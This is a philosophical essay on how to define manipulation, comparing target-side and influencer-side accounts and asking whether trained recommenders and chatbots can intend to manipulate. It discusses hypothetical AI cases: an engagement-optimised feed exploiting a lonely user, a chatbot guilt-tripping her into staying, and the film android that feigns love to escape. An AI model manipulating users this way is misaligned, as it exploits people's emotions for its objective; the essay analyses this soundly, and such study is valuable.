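# Defining manipulation by the influencer, and attributing intent to trained systems

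## What a definition of manipulation has to settle

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that most writers distinguish from both giving them good reasons and forcing them. Everyday examples include guilt trips, nagging, calculated flattery and "gaslighting" (making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on somebody else's). Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, dates the first philosophical papers on the word's meaning to the 1970s, and philosophers still disagree about what the examples have in common. The disagreement matters more in practice now that software chooses much of what people read and watch, and some software talks with them. Many definitions require the manipulator to intend something, and it is unclear whether software can intend anything.

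In an invented case, Dana has moved to a city where she knows nobody, and most evenings she looks at a social media app before bed. When she is about to put the phone down, the app shows her photographs of old friends at a party, or a notice that somebody has looked at her profile. She feels left out and scrolls for another hour. The photographs and notices are genuine, and nobody at the company decided to play on loneliness. The software tried thousands of arrangements of posts and notices and kept the ones that held people longest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a similar algorithm and raises the question of whether it manipulates its users, since a human who deliberately made the same choices would.

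If a designer had planned to show party photographs to lonely users because lonely users stay on the app, most people would readily call the result manipulation. If the app had simply listed posts by time, and the photographs had come up at eleven because the friends had just posted them, few people would call it that, although Dana would feel the same and scroll for the same hour. In the original story, a process with no evident intentions picked the photographs for their effect. Whether that process can be the influencer (whoever or whatever exerts the influence) in a case of manipulation, with Dana as its target, depends on what manipulation is.

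### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Cohen places manipulation alongside rational persuasion, deception and coercion. The company could use any of the other three on Dana, but the party photographs fit none of them. It would persuade her if it posted a truthful notice that a walking group for newcomers meets on Saturday, and she stayed to read the details. It would deceive her by inventing an admirer, and coerce her by threatening to publish her private messages if she logged off.

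Coercion resembles persuasion in that it works through reasons. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that a coercer relies on the victim to see a threat to her life as a good reason to comply; someone who cannot respond to reasons can be harmed but not coerced. Many milder forms of pressure fall between threats and arguments. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms with him, and the bioethicists who devised the case count it as manipulation.

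In Cohen's view, people can manipulate without deceiving and deceive without manipulating. Someone who asks to jump the queue at a photocopier "because I have to make some copies" has told the truth, and research that Cohen reports found this empty reason as effective as a real one. When a passer-by asks the ill-tempered Smith whether a street leads to the market, Smith lies that he has no idea, purely to avoid a conversation. Cohen sees nothing manipulative in this, since Smith did nothing to work on the stranger's psychology. That judgment appeals to intuition, and someone who thinks that manipulating a person just is leading her into a mistake could reply that Smith did that.

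A definition of manipulation as any influence other than persuasion, deception and coercion is too broad, because it would include dressing smartly for a job interview and smiling at a clerk, which hardly anybody calls manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk add that such a definition is only as clear as the concepts it excludes, and that theorists do not understand coercion or persuasion especially well as types of influence.

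### Where a definition can look

So a definition has to identify some positive feature that distinguishes manipulation. Many theorists look for it on the target's side, in what the influence does to her beliefs, desires, emotions or decision-making. On such a view, Dana's case depends mainly on whether feeling left out is a fitting response to a party that she could hardly have attended, and whether she decided in any serious sense to go on scrolling. Who or what arranged the posts matters much less. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish definitions by outcome, such as harm or lost autonomy, from definitions by process, such as hidden influence or influence that bypasses reason. They doubt that an outcome alone could suffice, since the same outcome can come about in many ways, as insomnia would also have kept Dana up.

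Some influencer-side definitions depend on the influencer's aim. On these, an influencer manipulates when it tries to make the target go wrong by the influencer's own standards, for instance by feeling an anxiety that the influencer considers baseless. Other definitions depend on whether the influencer cares about the target's reasons. A designer might wish Dana no ill, have no opinion about her feelings, and choose the photographs because they work, without caring whether they give her any reason to stay. Nobody aimed at Dana's loneliness in the original story, so the company is less likely to count as manipulative under a definition based on aim than under one based on indifference to her reasons.

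A definition can also look at why the influence occurs. The photographs are on Dana's screen at eleven because similar photographs kept similar people scrolling, whereas in the time-ordered feed they appear for an unrelated reason. This kind of explanation need not mention a mind, which makes it attractive for software. But a definition based on it may count too much as manipulation, since people also pass on a catchy tune because it is catchy.

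Cohen suspects that no definition will succeed. He finds counterexamples to each of the leading candidates and concludes that people need a practical feel for manipulation before they can apply the definitions at all. He may be right, but a definition with blurred edges would still be worth having if it got the central cases right and gave some principled guidance on Dana's case. Jongepier and Klenk borrow a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though mountains have no exact lower limit.

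Why manipulation is wrong, when it is wrong, is a separate question from what manipulation is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and most people would think him justified. The philosopher Allen Wood also objects that if wrongness were part of the definition, in the way that "murder" means wrongful homicide, "it was manipulative" could no longer be a reason for thinking an act wrong. Manipulation doesn't have to be harmful either. If Dana makes a friend during her extra hour online, the influence has done her good but may still have been manipulative.

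### Senses of intention

"I am so sorry that I manipulated you; I didn't mean to" is a strange apology. The philosopher Marcia Baron uses a similar example, which Jongepier and Klenk discuss, to suggest that manipulation involves some sort of intention. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements. The general requirement is that a manipulator be the kind of thing that can form intentions. The specific requirement is that it have an intention with a particular content, such as that the target believe something false. Someone who nags out of habit meets the general requirement but may well fail the specific one.

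"Intention" is ambiguous. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, imagine Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys his neighbour Alice's car, as he knew it would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three senses of the word, and all of them apply to Bob. When he buys the petrol on Monday, he has an intention for the future, to burn the garage. When he strikes the match on Friday, he does it with the intention of getting the money, and he burns the garage intentionally.

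The intention with which Bob acts concerns his reasons, which we can identify by imagining that a result will happen whatever he does. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire. If a falling tree were certain to crush Alice's car, he would still light it. So the money was among his reasons and the wrecked car was not. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* uses a test of failure, under which Bob did not intend to wreck the car because his plan would not have failed had it survived. Lawyers call it direct intent when someone brings about a result because he wants it, as an end or as a means, and oblique intent, a term that goes back to Jeremy Bentham, when he brings it about as a foreseen side effect.

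Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, surveys English and American law and concludes that a person must aim at what he directly intends but need not like it, so "wants" here should not be read as "likes". An English court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of exposing it. By the same reasoning, Bob directly intends to destroy his garage, even if he is fond of it. The result need not be likely either. An assassin who shoots someone from so far away that he expected to miss still intended to hit him.

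Oblique intent is stricter about likelihood. In Ashton's example, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers are virtually certain to die if it explodes. If a killer's purpose was not to cause death, jurors in England and Wales may infer the intent for murder only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and he realised this. The American Model Penal Code, on which many states draw, makes the same distinction between acting "purposely" and "knowingly". If Bob had seen only a modest chance that the flames would reach the car, he would at most have been reckless, which means consciously taking an unreasonable risk.

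A person can cause harm intentionally without acting with the intention of causing it. For example, a man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he learns the water is poisoned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. By the same reasoning, Bob destroys Alice's car intentionally. Someone can therefore manipulate a person intentionally without acting with the intention of making that person lonely.

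The distinction applies to Dana. Suppose an executive who wants long sessions picks the photographs himself. If he picks them because he knows they keep Dana scrolling by making her feel lonely, her loneliness is his means, and he intends it as directly as Bob intends to burn the garage. If curiosity about her friends keeps her scrolling, and she feels lonely afterwards because it is midnight and she is by herself, her loneliness is like Alice's car. She ends the hour equally lonely in both cases, but only in the first does the loneliness keep her scrolling.

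### How training produces behaviour

No executive picked Dana's photographs, though, and nobody wrote a rule about them. Developers of such a system start with a program that contains many adjustable numbers. They choose an objective, which is a quantity to increase, and run a procedure that changes the numbers little by little so that the quantity goes up. The result is a policy, the rule by which the trained system chooses its outputs from what it observes. As Ashton puts it, people supply the objective and the algorithms learn for themselves how to meet it.

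Developers usually train language models, the systems behind chatbots, in two stages. First, they have the model imitate passages from an enormous collection of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually followed gets a higher one. With enough of this training, a model can continue a contract, a love letter or a guilt trip, because people write all of these. In the second stage, human raters or another model score the model's outputs, and further adjustment makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more frequent. For a feed like Dana's, the score can come directly from behaviour, such as minutes spent on the app.

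The objective does not determine what the system learns. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that earns one point if the user watches and nothing otherwise. Half of the users like comedy and half like drama, but all of them watch anything that suits their taste and anything addictive. A policy that always matches the user's taste earns a perfect score, and so does a policy that always serves addictive material. Ward and colleagues call the first policy helpful and the second manipulative.

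A policy can also stop serving the objective when conditions change. Suppose that, during training, nearly all the users who responded to party photographs were awake late at night. The system may have learned to show such photographs to anybody late at night. That raised the score during training, but it doesn't when the user is a nurse on her night-shift break. Longer sessions were the system's objective, but saying that it seeks them would misdescribe its policy.

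This is one reason the claim "the app wanted Dana to feel lonely" is disputed. The speaker may mean only that loneliness raised the score, which the company's records might confirm. She may mean that the trained policy adapts to bring loneliness about, which requires seeing what the system does when circumstances change. Or she may mean that the software has something like a person's desire, which raises an old disagreement about what sorts of things act at all. A discussion of action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the activity of a fire from the acts of a nest-building ant or a stalking cat, and notes a long tradition of separating both from what human beings do intentionally. It is not obvious where trained software belongs among these.

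Ashton assumes that intent does not require a human brain. Oblique intent does require foresight, though, and he notes that some successful game-playing algorithms, the "model-free" ones, learn which choices are rewarded without explicitly predicting what their actions will cause. Dana's feed may well be of this type. He also expects software to be easier to judge than people in one respect, because an algorithm's estimates can be inspected. A trial judge once reminded jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head and look at his intent. Inspection works for a program that stores its forecasts explicitly, but in a large language model an inspector finds mostly adjustable numbers, and working out a forecast from them is itself a research problem.

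Many researchers prefer to avoid describing AI systems in terms of mental states. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan warns against applying words such as "believes" and "intends" to them. Carroll and colleagues, writing about manipulation, say that a system "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive". Ward and colleagues quote this phrase and object that its meaning is not precisely clear.

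## Definitions by the effect on the target

A target-side definition of manipulation is based on what happens to the target, which in Dana's case is the hour she loses and the state of mind that leads her to lose it. The influencer's aims matter only as evidence of what the effect will be. Dana loses the same hour whether a designer, an algorithm or the order of posting put the party photographs on her screen.

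### Choices, ideals and benefits

In 2014, Allen Wood described manipulation as influencing someone's choices by getting around or subverting her rational decision-making. It disrupts the ways of choosing that she would critically endorse if she thought about them clearly and made no mistakes. Dana may be quite content to scroll at midnight, but Wood's definition depends on whether she would endorse her way of setting a bedtime, which amounts to staying online until she stops feeling left out. If she thought it over at lunch the next day, she probably wouldn't.

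"Getting round" a person's reason can be read too narrowly or too broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if it means influencing behaviour with no input from deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising to work, then the definition excludes guilt trips and nagging, because their targets do think about them. If it means any influence that isn't an argument, then graphic pictures of a smoker's lungs count as manipulative. The second half of Wood's definition helps exclude the pictures, since most smokers, thinking clearly, would accept a frightening picture as a fair way to learn what smoking does.

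The philosopher Anne Barnhill's published definition (2014) instead says that to manipulate someone is to influence her beliefs, desires or emotions directly, so that she falls short of the ideals for such states, in ways that are typically not in her self-interest or are unlikely to be in it on this occasion. An ideal is a standard that a mental state can meet or miss. For example, a belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. Barnhill worked towards this wording in a workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, by comparing pairs of similar cases. In one pair, someone selling a house bakes cookies before a viewing so that buyers will like the smell, and a baker puts fresh cookies in an open window. Barnhill thinks only the seller manipulates people, because a nice smell is a poor reason to buy a house but a good reason to buy a cookie. Similarly,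 a father manipulates his daughter if he makes her feel terrible about booking a holiday, but not if he makes her feel terrible about embezzling from her employer.

The clause about self-interest comes from some invented cases about President George W. Bush. In one, an adviser tells him that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and he invades a country for that reason. His motives fall far short of any decent ideal, but Barnhill considers this advice, not manipulation. In another, his vice president gets the same decision out of him by flattering his image of himself as a cowboy, which she does count as manipulation. She explains that stoking a person's self-interest typically serves it, whereas playing on his insecurity typically doesn't. The word "typically" matters because, in Barnhill's view, a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine has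 manipulated him, even though he is better off. On the trickery account, manipulators try to make people fall short of ideals. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Barnhill as adding a requirement that manipulation hurt the target's self-interest. That is stronger than what she requires, since the nurse's patient comes to no harm.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) summarises Kenton and colleagues' definition of manipulation by language agents, meaning systems that act by producing text. The human's response must benefit the system, and the system must have bypassed the human's rational deliberation, given them a faulty mental state, or exposed them to repercussions for not complying. These alternatives roughly match the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's three families of definitions: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure.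 Kenton and colleagues leave out intent. They judge benefit by the system's objective, so a longer conversation benefits a chatbot trained to prolong conversations. They concede that the definition may be too broad, because a story that plays on a reader's emotions could satisfy it.

### The case for looking at the target

People object to manipulation largely because of what it does to the target. If somebody frightens Dana into a bad decision, she objects that she decided out of fear, and her objection would be much the same if the person had frightened her without thinking. A target-side definition makes this harm part of what manipulation is. Anyone who defines manipulation by the influencer has to explain why the influencer's state of mind should make things worse for Dana.

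Sophie Gibert (2023) disputes this explanation of the harm in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*. She argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates the target's rights against interference, not because it damages the target's reasoning. People can violate these rights without preventing anyone from acting autonomously. A target-side theorist could accept this and still use damaged reasoning to identify manipulation, but could no longer claim that the definition also explains what is bad about it.

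A more practical advantage is that nobody has to establish what the influencer was thinking. A company could show one version of a feed to half its users and another version to the rest, then compare how long they stayed and how they felt afterwards. But an investigator still has to find out something about the target's mind, which can be difficult. Carroll and colleagues discuss this problem for covertness, the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. The simplest approach is to ask people, but they may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself can prompt them to say that it influenced them. Companies also seldom permit research on their recommenders that might embarrass them.

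These definitions depend on harm to the target, so they allow for manipulation that nobody intends. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* opens with the film *Ex Machina*, in which an android, Ava, pretends to love an engineer so that he will help her escape, and then leaves him to die. Barnhill's published definition doesn't require us to settle whether Ava really intends anything, because the engineer falsely believes that she loves him and this belief leads to his death.

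### Mud and strangers

Jane believes that treading on a crack in the pavement brings bad luck. She mistakes a streak of dried mud for a crack and steps round it. Nobody would normally say that the mud had manipulated her, but it seems to meet both Barnhill's published definition and Wood's. It seems to meet Barnhill's because it directly gave her a false belief, and false beliefs are typically bad for people. It seems to meet Wood's because Jane would hardly endorse choosing her path by superstition and a misperception if she thought clearly about it.

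Influence can bypass someone's reasoning without being manipulation, even when it comes from a person. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes Daniel, who sees a stranger resembling his ex-partner and suddenly wants to get drunk and relive the early excitement of the relationship. The stranger has changed his desires in a way that bypasses his rational decision-making, but she hasn't manipulated him and may not even have noticed him.

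One reply is to accept that the mud manipulates Jane. Trees can injure people and appearances can mislead them without any mind being involved, and perhaps manipulation is the same. Carroll and colleagues come close to this position when they remark that an untrained system with random internal numbers could in principle behave in a maximally manipulative way, though the probability is tiny. The reply is consistent, and it would suit someone who only wants to protect people from certain effects, since a council that wanted to spare Jane would clean the pavement whether or not the mud counted as manipulating her. But the definition would then cover sunsets and many honest mistakes. It would also fail to separate Dana's feed from the time-ordered one, so it could not explain what was objectionable about Dana's feed in particular.

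Barnhill's requirement that the influence be direct doesn't exclude these cases. She introduced it to exclude the case of a father who secretly gives his daughter ecstasy to make her agreeable, which she doesn't regard as manipulation. She admits that "directly" is imprecise. Any more precise version would still have to count the smell of cookies in a house for sale as a direct influence, and a smell seems no more direct than the sight of mud or of a face.

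Requiring that the influencer benefit excludes the mud, which gains nothing from Jane's detour, and the stranger, who gains nothing from Daniel's drinking, but it still includes some cases that aren't manipulation. Suppose that the stranger runs the bar Daniel has just walked into, and asks what he would like in a voice that also happens to sound like his ex-partner's. He drinks all evening and she takes the money. She has communicated with him, his response has benefited her, and his deliberation had little to do with it. This meets Kenton and colleagues' definition, with a person in place of the language agent, but the stranger hasn't manipulated anyone. The case seems to lack a connection between the benefit and her behaviour, since she would have looked and sounded the same even if that had driven customers away.

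Barnhill's workshop draft excluded accidents by requiring the influencer to act intentionally. Restoring the word "intentionally" would deal with Jane and Daniel, but these definitions would lose their main attraction for anyone thinking about machines. The philosophers writing for Cardiff University think we can either revise the intention-free approach so that it counts algorithms and excludes the stranger, or admit that we don't really know what we mean when we say that machines manipulate us. They are optimistic about revising it. One candidate is the explanation condition, which requires a manipulative behaviour to occur partly because it tends to have its influence. That would deal with the mud and the stranger, but it concerns where the behaviour comes from, so anyone who adopts it no longer defines manipulation by the effect on the target alone.

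### Good reasons as tools

Accidents suggest that target-side definitions include too much. These definitions also seem to leave out cases of manipulation in which the target thinks well. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that someone can manipulate a person while giving her only good reasons and sound arguments. He reaches this conclusion by considering several meanings of "bypass or subvert" and looking for a counterexample to each.

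Gorin begins with a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists and quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. The tactic depends on the voters' ability to reason, since they have to infer that he is like them and count this as a reason to vote for him. So manipulators don't always bypass reason. They may instead interfere with it, as when officials frighten the public before introducing a security bill. A manipulator can also exploit a weakness that is already in a person's mind, without interfering with their reasoning. In another of Gorin's cases, a ninety-year-old woman insists on an expensive treatment that her doctor thinks futile. The doctor tells her, truthfully, that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she turns it down.

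All of these people end up deciding badly by their own standards, which suggests that manipulation might be whatever stops a person's reason from serving her own ends. Gorin's counterexample is Jacques, who believes in God and is convinced that without God he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques considers them calmly, accepts them and kills himself. He reasoned well, given his beliefs. One could answer that his reasoning was still bad by an objective standard, since the absence of God is no good reason for suicide, and that James exploited a mistake Jacques had already made.

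Gorin tries to block that answer with a case in which the target has good reasons by any standard. A candidate, Green, cares only about global warming and knows that she cannot win on it. She asks polling experts which policies are popular, adopts those policies whether or not she agrees with them, argues for them persuasively and wins. Then she pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also correct, so people who vote for her because of her platform have good reason to. He still thinks she manipulates them.

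However, Green's voters do make an important mistake by relying on her platform to predict what she will do in office, because it is a poor guide. Wood could say that they would not endorse choosing a president without knowing her main purpose, and Barnhill could say that they hold a false belief that does not benefit them.

The reverse case avoids this difficulty. Suppose a rival candidate cares nothing about the environment. Her polls show that voters would respond to a sound case for cutting emissions, so she makes one, wins and cuts emissions. Her voters believe true things for good reasons and get what they voted for. They are wrong only about her motives, and many of them may not care about those. But if the polls had come out differently, she would have argued the other side just as fluently. It is natural to call her manipulative, and Gorin's argument supports this, because a manipulator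 who cares only whether a reason will influence people will use a good one whenever it works better than a bad one.

A defender of target-side definitions might treat the voters' mistake about her motives as the damage. Gorin's earlier draft, *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, gives this idea some support. It describes an employee who praises his boss's work sincerely, but only to get into her good graces. Gorin thinks the employee deceives her about what he is doing. But if a hidden motive is enough by itself, many ordinary interactions count as manipulation. A shop assistant who recommends the best kettle in the shop because she is on commission would be manipulating her customer.

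I think the defender's better reply is to separate what a person does from what happens to someone else.

The candidate behaved manipulatively, but no voter was manipulated, just as a man can be dishonest even when nobody believes him. Gorin would disagree. He imagines a friend who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months, and who gives you sensible advice and sound arguments until then so that you will trust him. The friend has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks that if you later read his journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along. The defender can answer that you would learn something bad about your friend from the journal, but nothing bad about your beliefs, which were true and well supported.

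Defining manipulation by its effect on the target is coherent, but it ignores how the influencer chooses what to say. A chatbot might give its user sound arguments on Monday because they happen to work, and unsound ones on Tuesday because those work better. Someone who looks only at the user would find nothing wrong on Monday, although the chatbot chose its words in the same way on both days.

### When the influencer shapes the standard

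Wood's definition relies on what the target would endorse, but an influencer may be able to change that too. In his draft, Gorin considers a person who has a desire and a settled wish not to act on it. An influencer could strengthen the desire until she gives in against her better judgment, which Wood's definition would easily cover. Or he could change the wish instead, so that she acts on the desire with full approval. In Gorin's example, subliminal messages make someone want to slap her friend and also want to be the kind of person who wants that.

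More realistically, over a year the app could gradually weaken Dana's idea that evenings are for sleep and for seeing people. Asked at lunch, she would then say that evenings are for keeping up with the feed, and that she is happy to let it decide when she goes to bed. The more thoroughly the app has changed her, the more readily she passes the endorsement test. Wood's proviso that she must think clearly and make no mistakes would catch a change that rested on a false belief, but her new idea of a good evening need not contain any factual error.

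One way to repair the test is to ask what she would think of the process that changed her. Gorin examines a proposal of this kind from the philosopher John Christman's analysis of autonomy. Christman counts a desire as a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided that nothing inhibited her self-reflection and that she was minimally rational and not deceiving herself. Gorin objects that whether she would resist depends on her other attitudes, which the influencer may also have shaped. The same question then applies to those attitudes, and so on without end. The condition about self-reflection rules out brainwashing, but not offering her a limited set of options or presenting them in a chosen order.

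Another repair is to use the standards that the target held before the influence began. Carroll and colleagues find this baseline too strict, because people change without being manipulated, and many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed. They also describe a more refined baseline, which compares the target with the person she would have become without the system. This proposal is promising because researchers can at least attempt the measurement, and Carroll and others had already tried to estimate such "natural shifts" in the preferences of people who use recommenders. But the comparison shows only that the influence changed her standards, not that the change was bad. A good music teacher also leaves a pupil with standards she would never have acquired alone, without manipulating her.

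Barnhill's definition does better here, because falling short of an ideal does not depend on the target's approval. If it is a mistake to care more about a feed than about sleep, Dana makes that mistake even if she happily defends it. But it is hard to say whose ideals count. In the draft they were the manipulator's. The published wording doesn't specify, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill thinks that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point. Other philosophers hold that the ideals must be objective. In Barnhill's example of a sad film, people who disagree about whether it is manipulative are disagreeing about how sad it ought to make them. That hardly matters for a film, but a recommender serves millions of people with different ideas of how to spend an evening, and somebody would have to decide which of those ideas are faulty before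 anyone could say whether it had manipulated them. Kenton and colleagues face the same question when they refer to a "faulty mental state".

### What a machine would have to do

None of these definitions requires a machine to have beliefs, foresight or a plan. Under Wood's, a machine manipulates a person if its outputs disrupt ways of choosing that she would endorse. Under Barnhill's, it manipulates her if its outputs make her states of mind worse in ways that are typically or probably not in her interest. Dana's feed would meet Barnhill's definition if feeling left out was an unfitting response to the photographs and losing sleep was not in her interest.

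The definition by Kenton and colleagues requires slightly more. Suppose a chatbot tells Dana it will be lonely if she logs off, and she feels guilty and stays. If its developers trained it to prolong conversations, her staying benefits it in the required sense, and guilt about abandoning a program is plausibly a faulty mental state. Carroll and colleagues warn that the training objective doesn't always determine whether there is a benefit, because a model may have picked up manipulative phrases from the human text it learned to imitate.

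In each case, an investigator would have to show that the outputs caused the change and defend a standard by which the change was for the worse. For the chatbot, he would also have to show that her staying served its objective. He would not need to examine the system's internals or determine what it was trying to do.

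## Definitions by the influencer's aim

Defining manipulation as something that one party tries to do to another excludes the accidents that cause problems for target-side definitions, such as a streak of mud misleading Jane. The philosopher Robert Noggle has developed the best-known definition of this kind. His 1996 paper begins with eight examples of influence, including lies, open temptation and playing on somebody's emotional weaknesses. He thought all eight were manipulation, and he looked to the influencer's purpose for what they had in common.

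### Levers and their settings

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, explains Noggle's argument before criticising it. Noggle pictures a person's beliefs, desires and emotions as levers, each with an ideal setting. A belief should be true and relevant to the situation. A desire should agree with what the person believes she has reason to do, so a craving that somebody has conditioned into her falls short. An emotion should make what matters most stand out. Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation also lists a standard for attention, which a person fails to meet when she dwells on a point that has little bearing on her choice.

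On this view, which other philosophers call the trickery account, someone acts manipulatively when they try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago knows that Othello's wife is faithful but tries to convince Othello that she isn't, so he aims at both a false belief and unwarranted jealousy. Because the account concerns the attempt, Iago would have acted manipulatively even if Othello hadn't believed him. Preventing a lever from moving to its ideal setting can also be manipulative. For example, a man might hide a reassuring letter from the hospital so that his mother keeps worrying when she would otherwise have stopped.

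### Whose ideals count

People who agree that an emotion should suit the situation can still disagree about whether a slight calls for anger or only annoyance, so a definition of manipulation has to specify whose ideals apply. Noggle considers three options. He sets aside objective ideals because he doubts that there is an objective standard for every emotion. He rejects the target's own ideals because the influencer often doesn't know them and so couldn't tell whether he was manipulating her. He therefore uses the ideals that the influencer holds for the target at the time. These may differ from the ideals the influencer holds for himself. For example, a father may think that a six-year-old ought to be wildly excited about snow without thinking that he should be too.

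Noggle's definition makes manipulation resemble lying, because both depend on what the influencer believes. If a man tells his guest that the last train has gone, believing that it hasn't, most people would say he lied, even if a timetable change had made his statement true. Similarly, whether someone manipulates another person depends on what he thinks that person's ideal state of mind would be. The resemblance helps explain why manipulation is usually wrong, since we already object to lying. The definition also excuses honest mistakes, so a friend who frightens Dana about a harmless mole because she thinks it is dangerous hasn't manipulated her.

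Noggle also accepts that a racist who stirs up racial fear does not act manipulatively if he sincerely believes that his listeners ought to feel it, though what he does may be far worse than manipulation. Werner replies that this conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison with lying, because some philosophers hold that a lie must be false as well as seem false to the speaker. Someone who takes that view of lying could likewise hold that a manipulator must aim at a state of mind that really is faulty.

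Suppose a designer picks party photographs to show Dana because they will make her feel left out. He manipulates her if he thinks it silly to feel left out of a party three hundred miles away, but not if he thinks anyone who moves away from her friends ought to feel wretched about it. His action and his commercial reason are the same in both cases.

### Influence that hides

Another influential definition depends on concealment. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weak points in how she makes them. "Targeting" suggests that somebody has a purpose. "Covertly" means that she is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. They contrast manipulation with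 persuasion and coercion, which happen in the open. Dana's case seems to fit, since she sees the photographs but has no practical way of learning why they appear when they do.

But people often manipulate each other openly. In Barnhill's example, which Klenk quotes, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her things like "your mother and I will be sick with fear", until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice can see exactly what he is doing. In one of Gorin's cases, a man competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion openly tempts her to drink so that she will lose the promotion. Klenk adds an online case. Zaire, a marketing expert, never planned to have children, but as she turns thirty she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but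 she still begins to have doubts.

According to Werner, Susser and co-authors would treat open influence as either coercion or persuasion, perhaps persuasion by bad reasons. Mike's remarks could pass as a bad reason for staying at home. But the recovering alcoholic's case fits neither category, because she is given no reason to drink and nobody forces her to. The reply also excludes guilt trips, which are among the most common things people call manipulation. The definition may still work well enough for someone who cares mainly about what companies do with personal data.

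Klenk has another objection, which doesn't rely on intuitions about guilt. A car salesman tells a buyer to imagine her colleagues' faces when they see her in the more expensive model. If she notices that he is playing on her pride, the influence is no longer hidden, so by this definition he hasn't manipulated her. Whether he did therefore depends on how alert she was. Defining manipulation as attempted hidden influence would avoid this, but Klenk reports that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject that change. They hold that, strictly speaking, a manipulator succeeds only when the target is unaware. Their view is defensible if the definition covers only whether the buyer was manipulated, and not whether the salesman behaved manipulatively.

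Belohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. Noggle's counterexample, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows what the teenager intends and knows that the nagging will stop when the phone arrives.

Mike's guilt trip is also a problem for Noggle's trickery account. In Barnhill's story, Mike thinks his daughter Janice *should* feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. He is trying to move her towards his ideal, so on Noggle's account he doesn't act manipulatively. Anyone who thinks Mike obviously manipulates Janice has a reason to reject both definitions.

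### Pressure and weakness of will

Nagging raises another problem, because it isn't clear that a nag wants his target to think or feel anything faulty. *Interpersonal Manipulation* supports this objection with two cases. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." Taylor needs somewhere cheap to live, so he moves into a fraternity where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking, but he drinks to keep his room.

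The trickery account covers Mark if he is bluffing, because he is then trying to give Carola a false belief. But if he means it, her belief is true and her alarm is fitting. Taylor may also be right that his place in the house depends on drinking. Klenk concludes that people can manipulate without trickery.

Noggle now concedes that his original account has difficulty with pressure, and he has replaced it with a broader one. According to the publisher's summary of his *Manipulation* (2025), manipulation is influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. The mistake can be a false belief, or it can be akrasia (weakness of will), which means acting against one's own better judgment. Noggle holds that manipulative pressure works when, and because, the target gives in akratically. For example, a parent buys her thirteen-year-old a phone because she can't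 stand another evening of whining, though she still thinks a child that age shouldn't have one.

That description plausibly fits many parents. It fits Taylor if he drinks each beer thinking that he ought to refuse. But he may have decided that drinking two beers a night is worth it for a cheap room, in which case he acts on his better judgment. Carola's choice is more clearly sensible, since a bad lunch matters much less than keeping her husband from harm. Noggle could reply that Mark has threatened her, and that effective threats count as coercion. That reply is harder to apply to the patient who takes a drug only to stay on good terms with her doctor, because her choice isn't obviously weak-willed and she faces little threat. Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure always works through akrasia, and Noggle himself writes that it "remains to be seen" whether the claim will convince people.

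The new account also depends less on the influencer's aim. Whether nagging a parent counts as manipulation now depends partly on whether the parent gives in against her own judgment. In 2020, Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. The book's summary instead describes an influence that "operates by" introducing a mistake, and this wording doesn't by itself require anyone to intend the mistake. Werner notes that Noggle called the 2020 version an extension of his original view and not a revision, so Noggle may still think that the influencer's standards decide what counts as a mistake.

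### The cafeteria and the donkey

A school cafeteria manager puts healthy food where he knows pupils will take more of it. This is a standard example of a nudge, a subtle change in how a choice is presented that is meant to lead people to choose better. *Interpersonal Manipulation* counts it as manipulation but asks which ideal the manager wants the pupils to miss, since he wants them to eat well and thinks they have good reason to.

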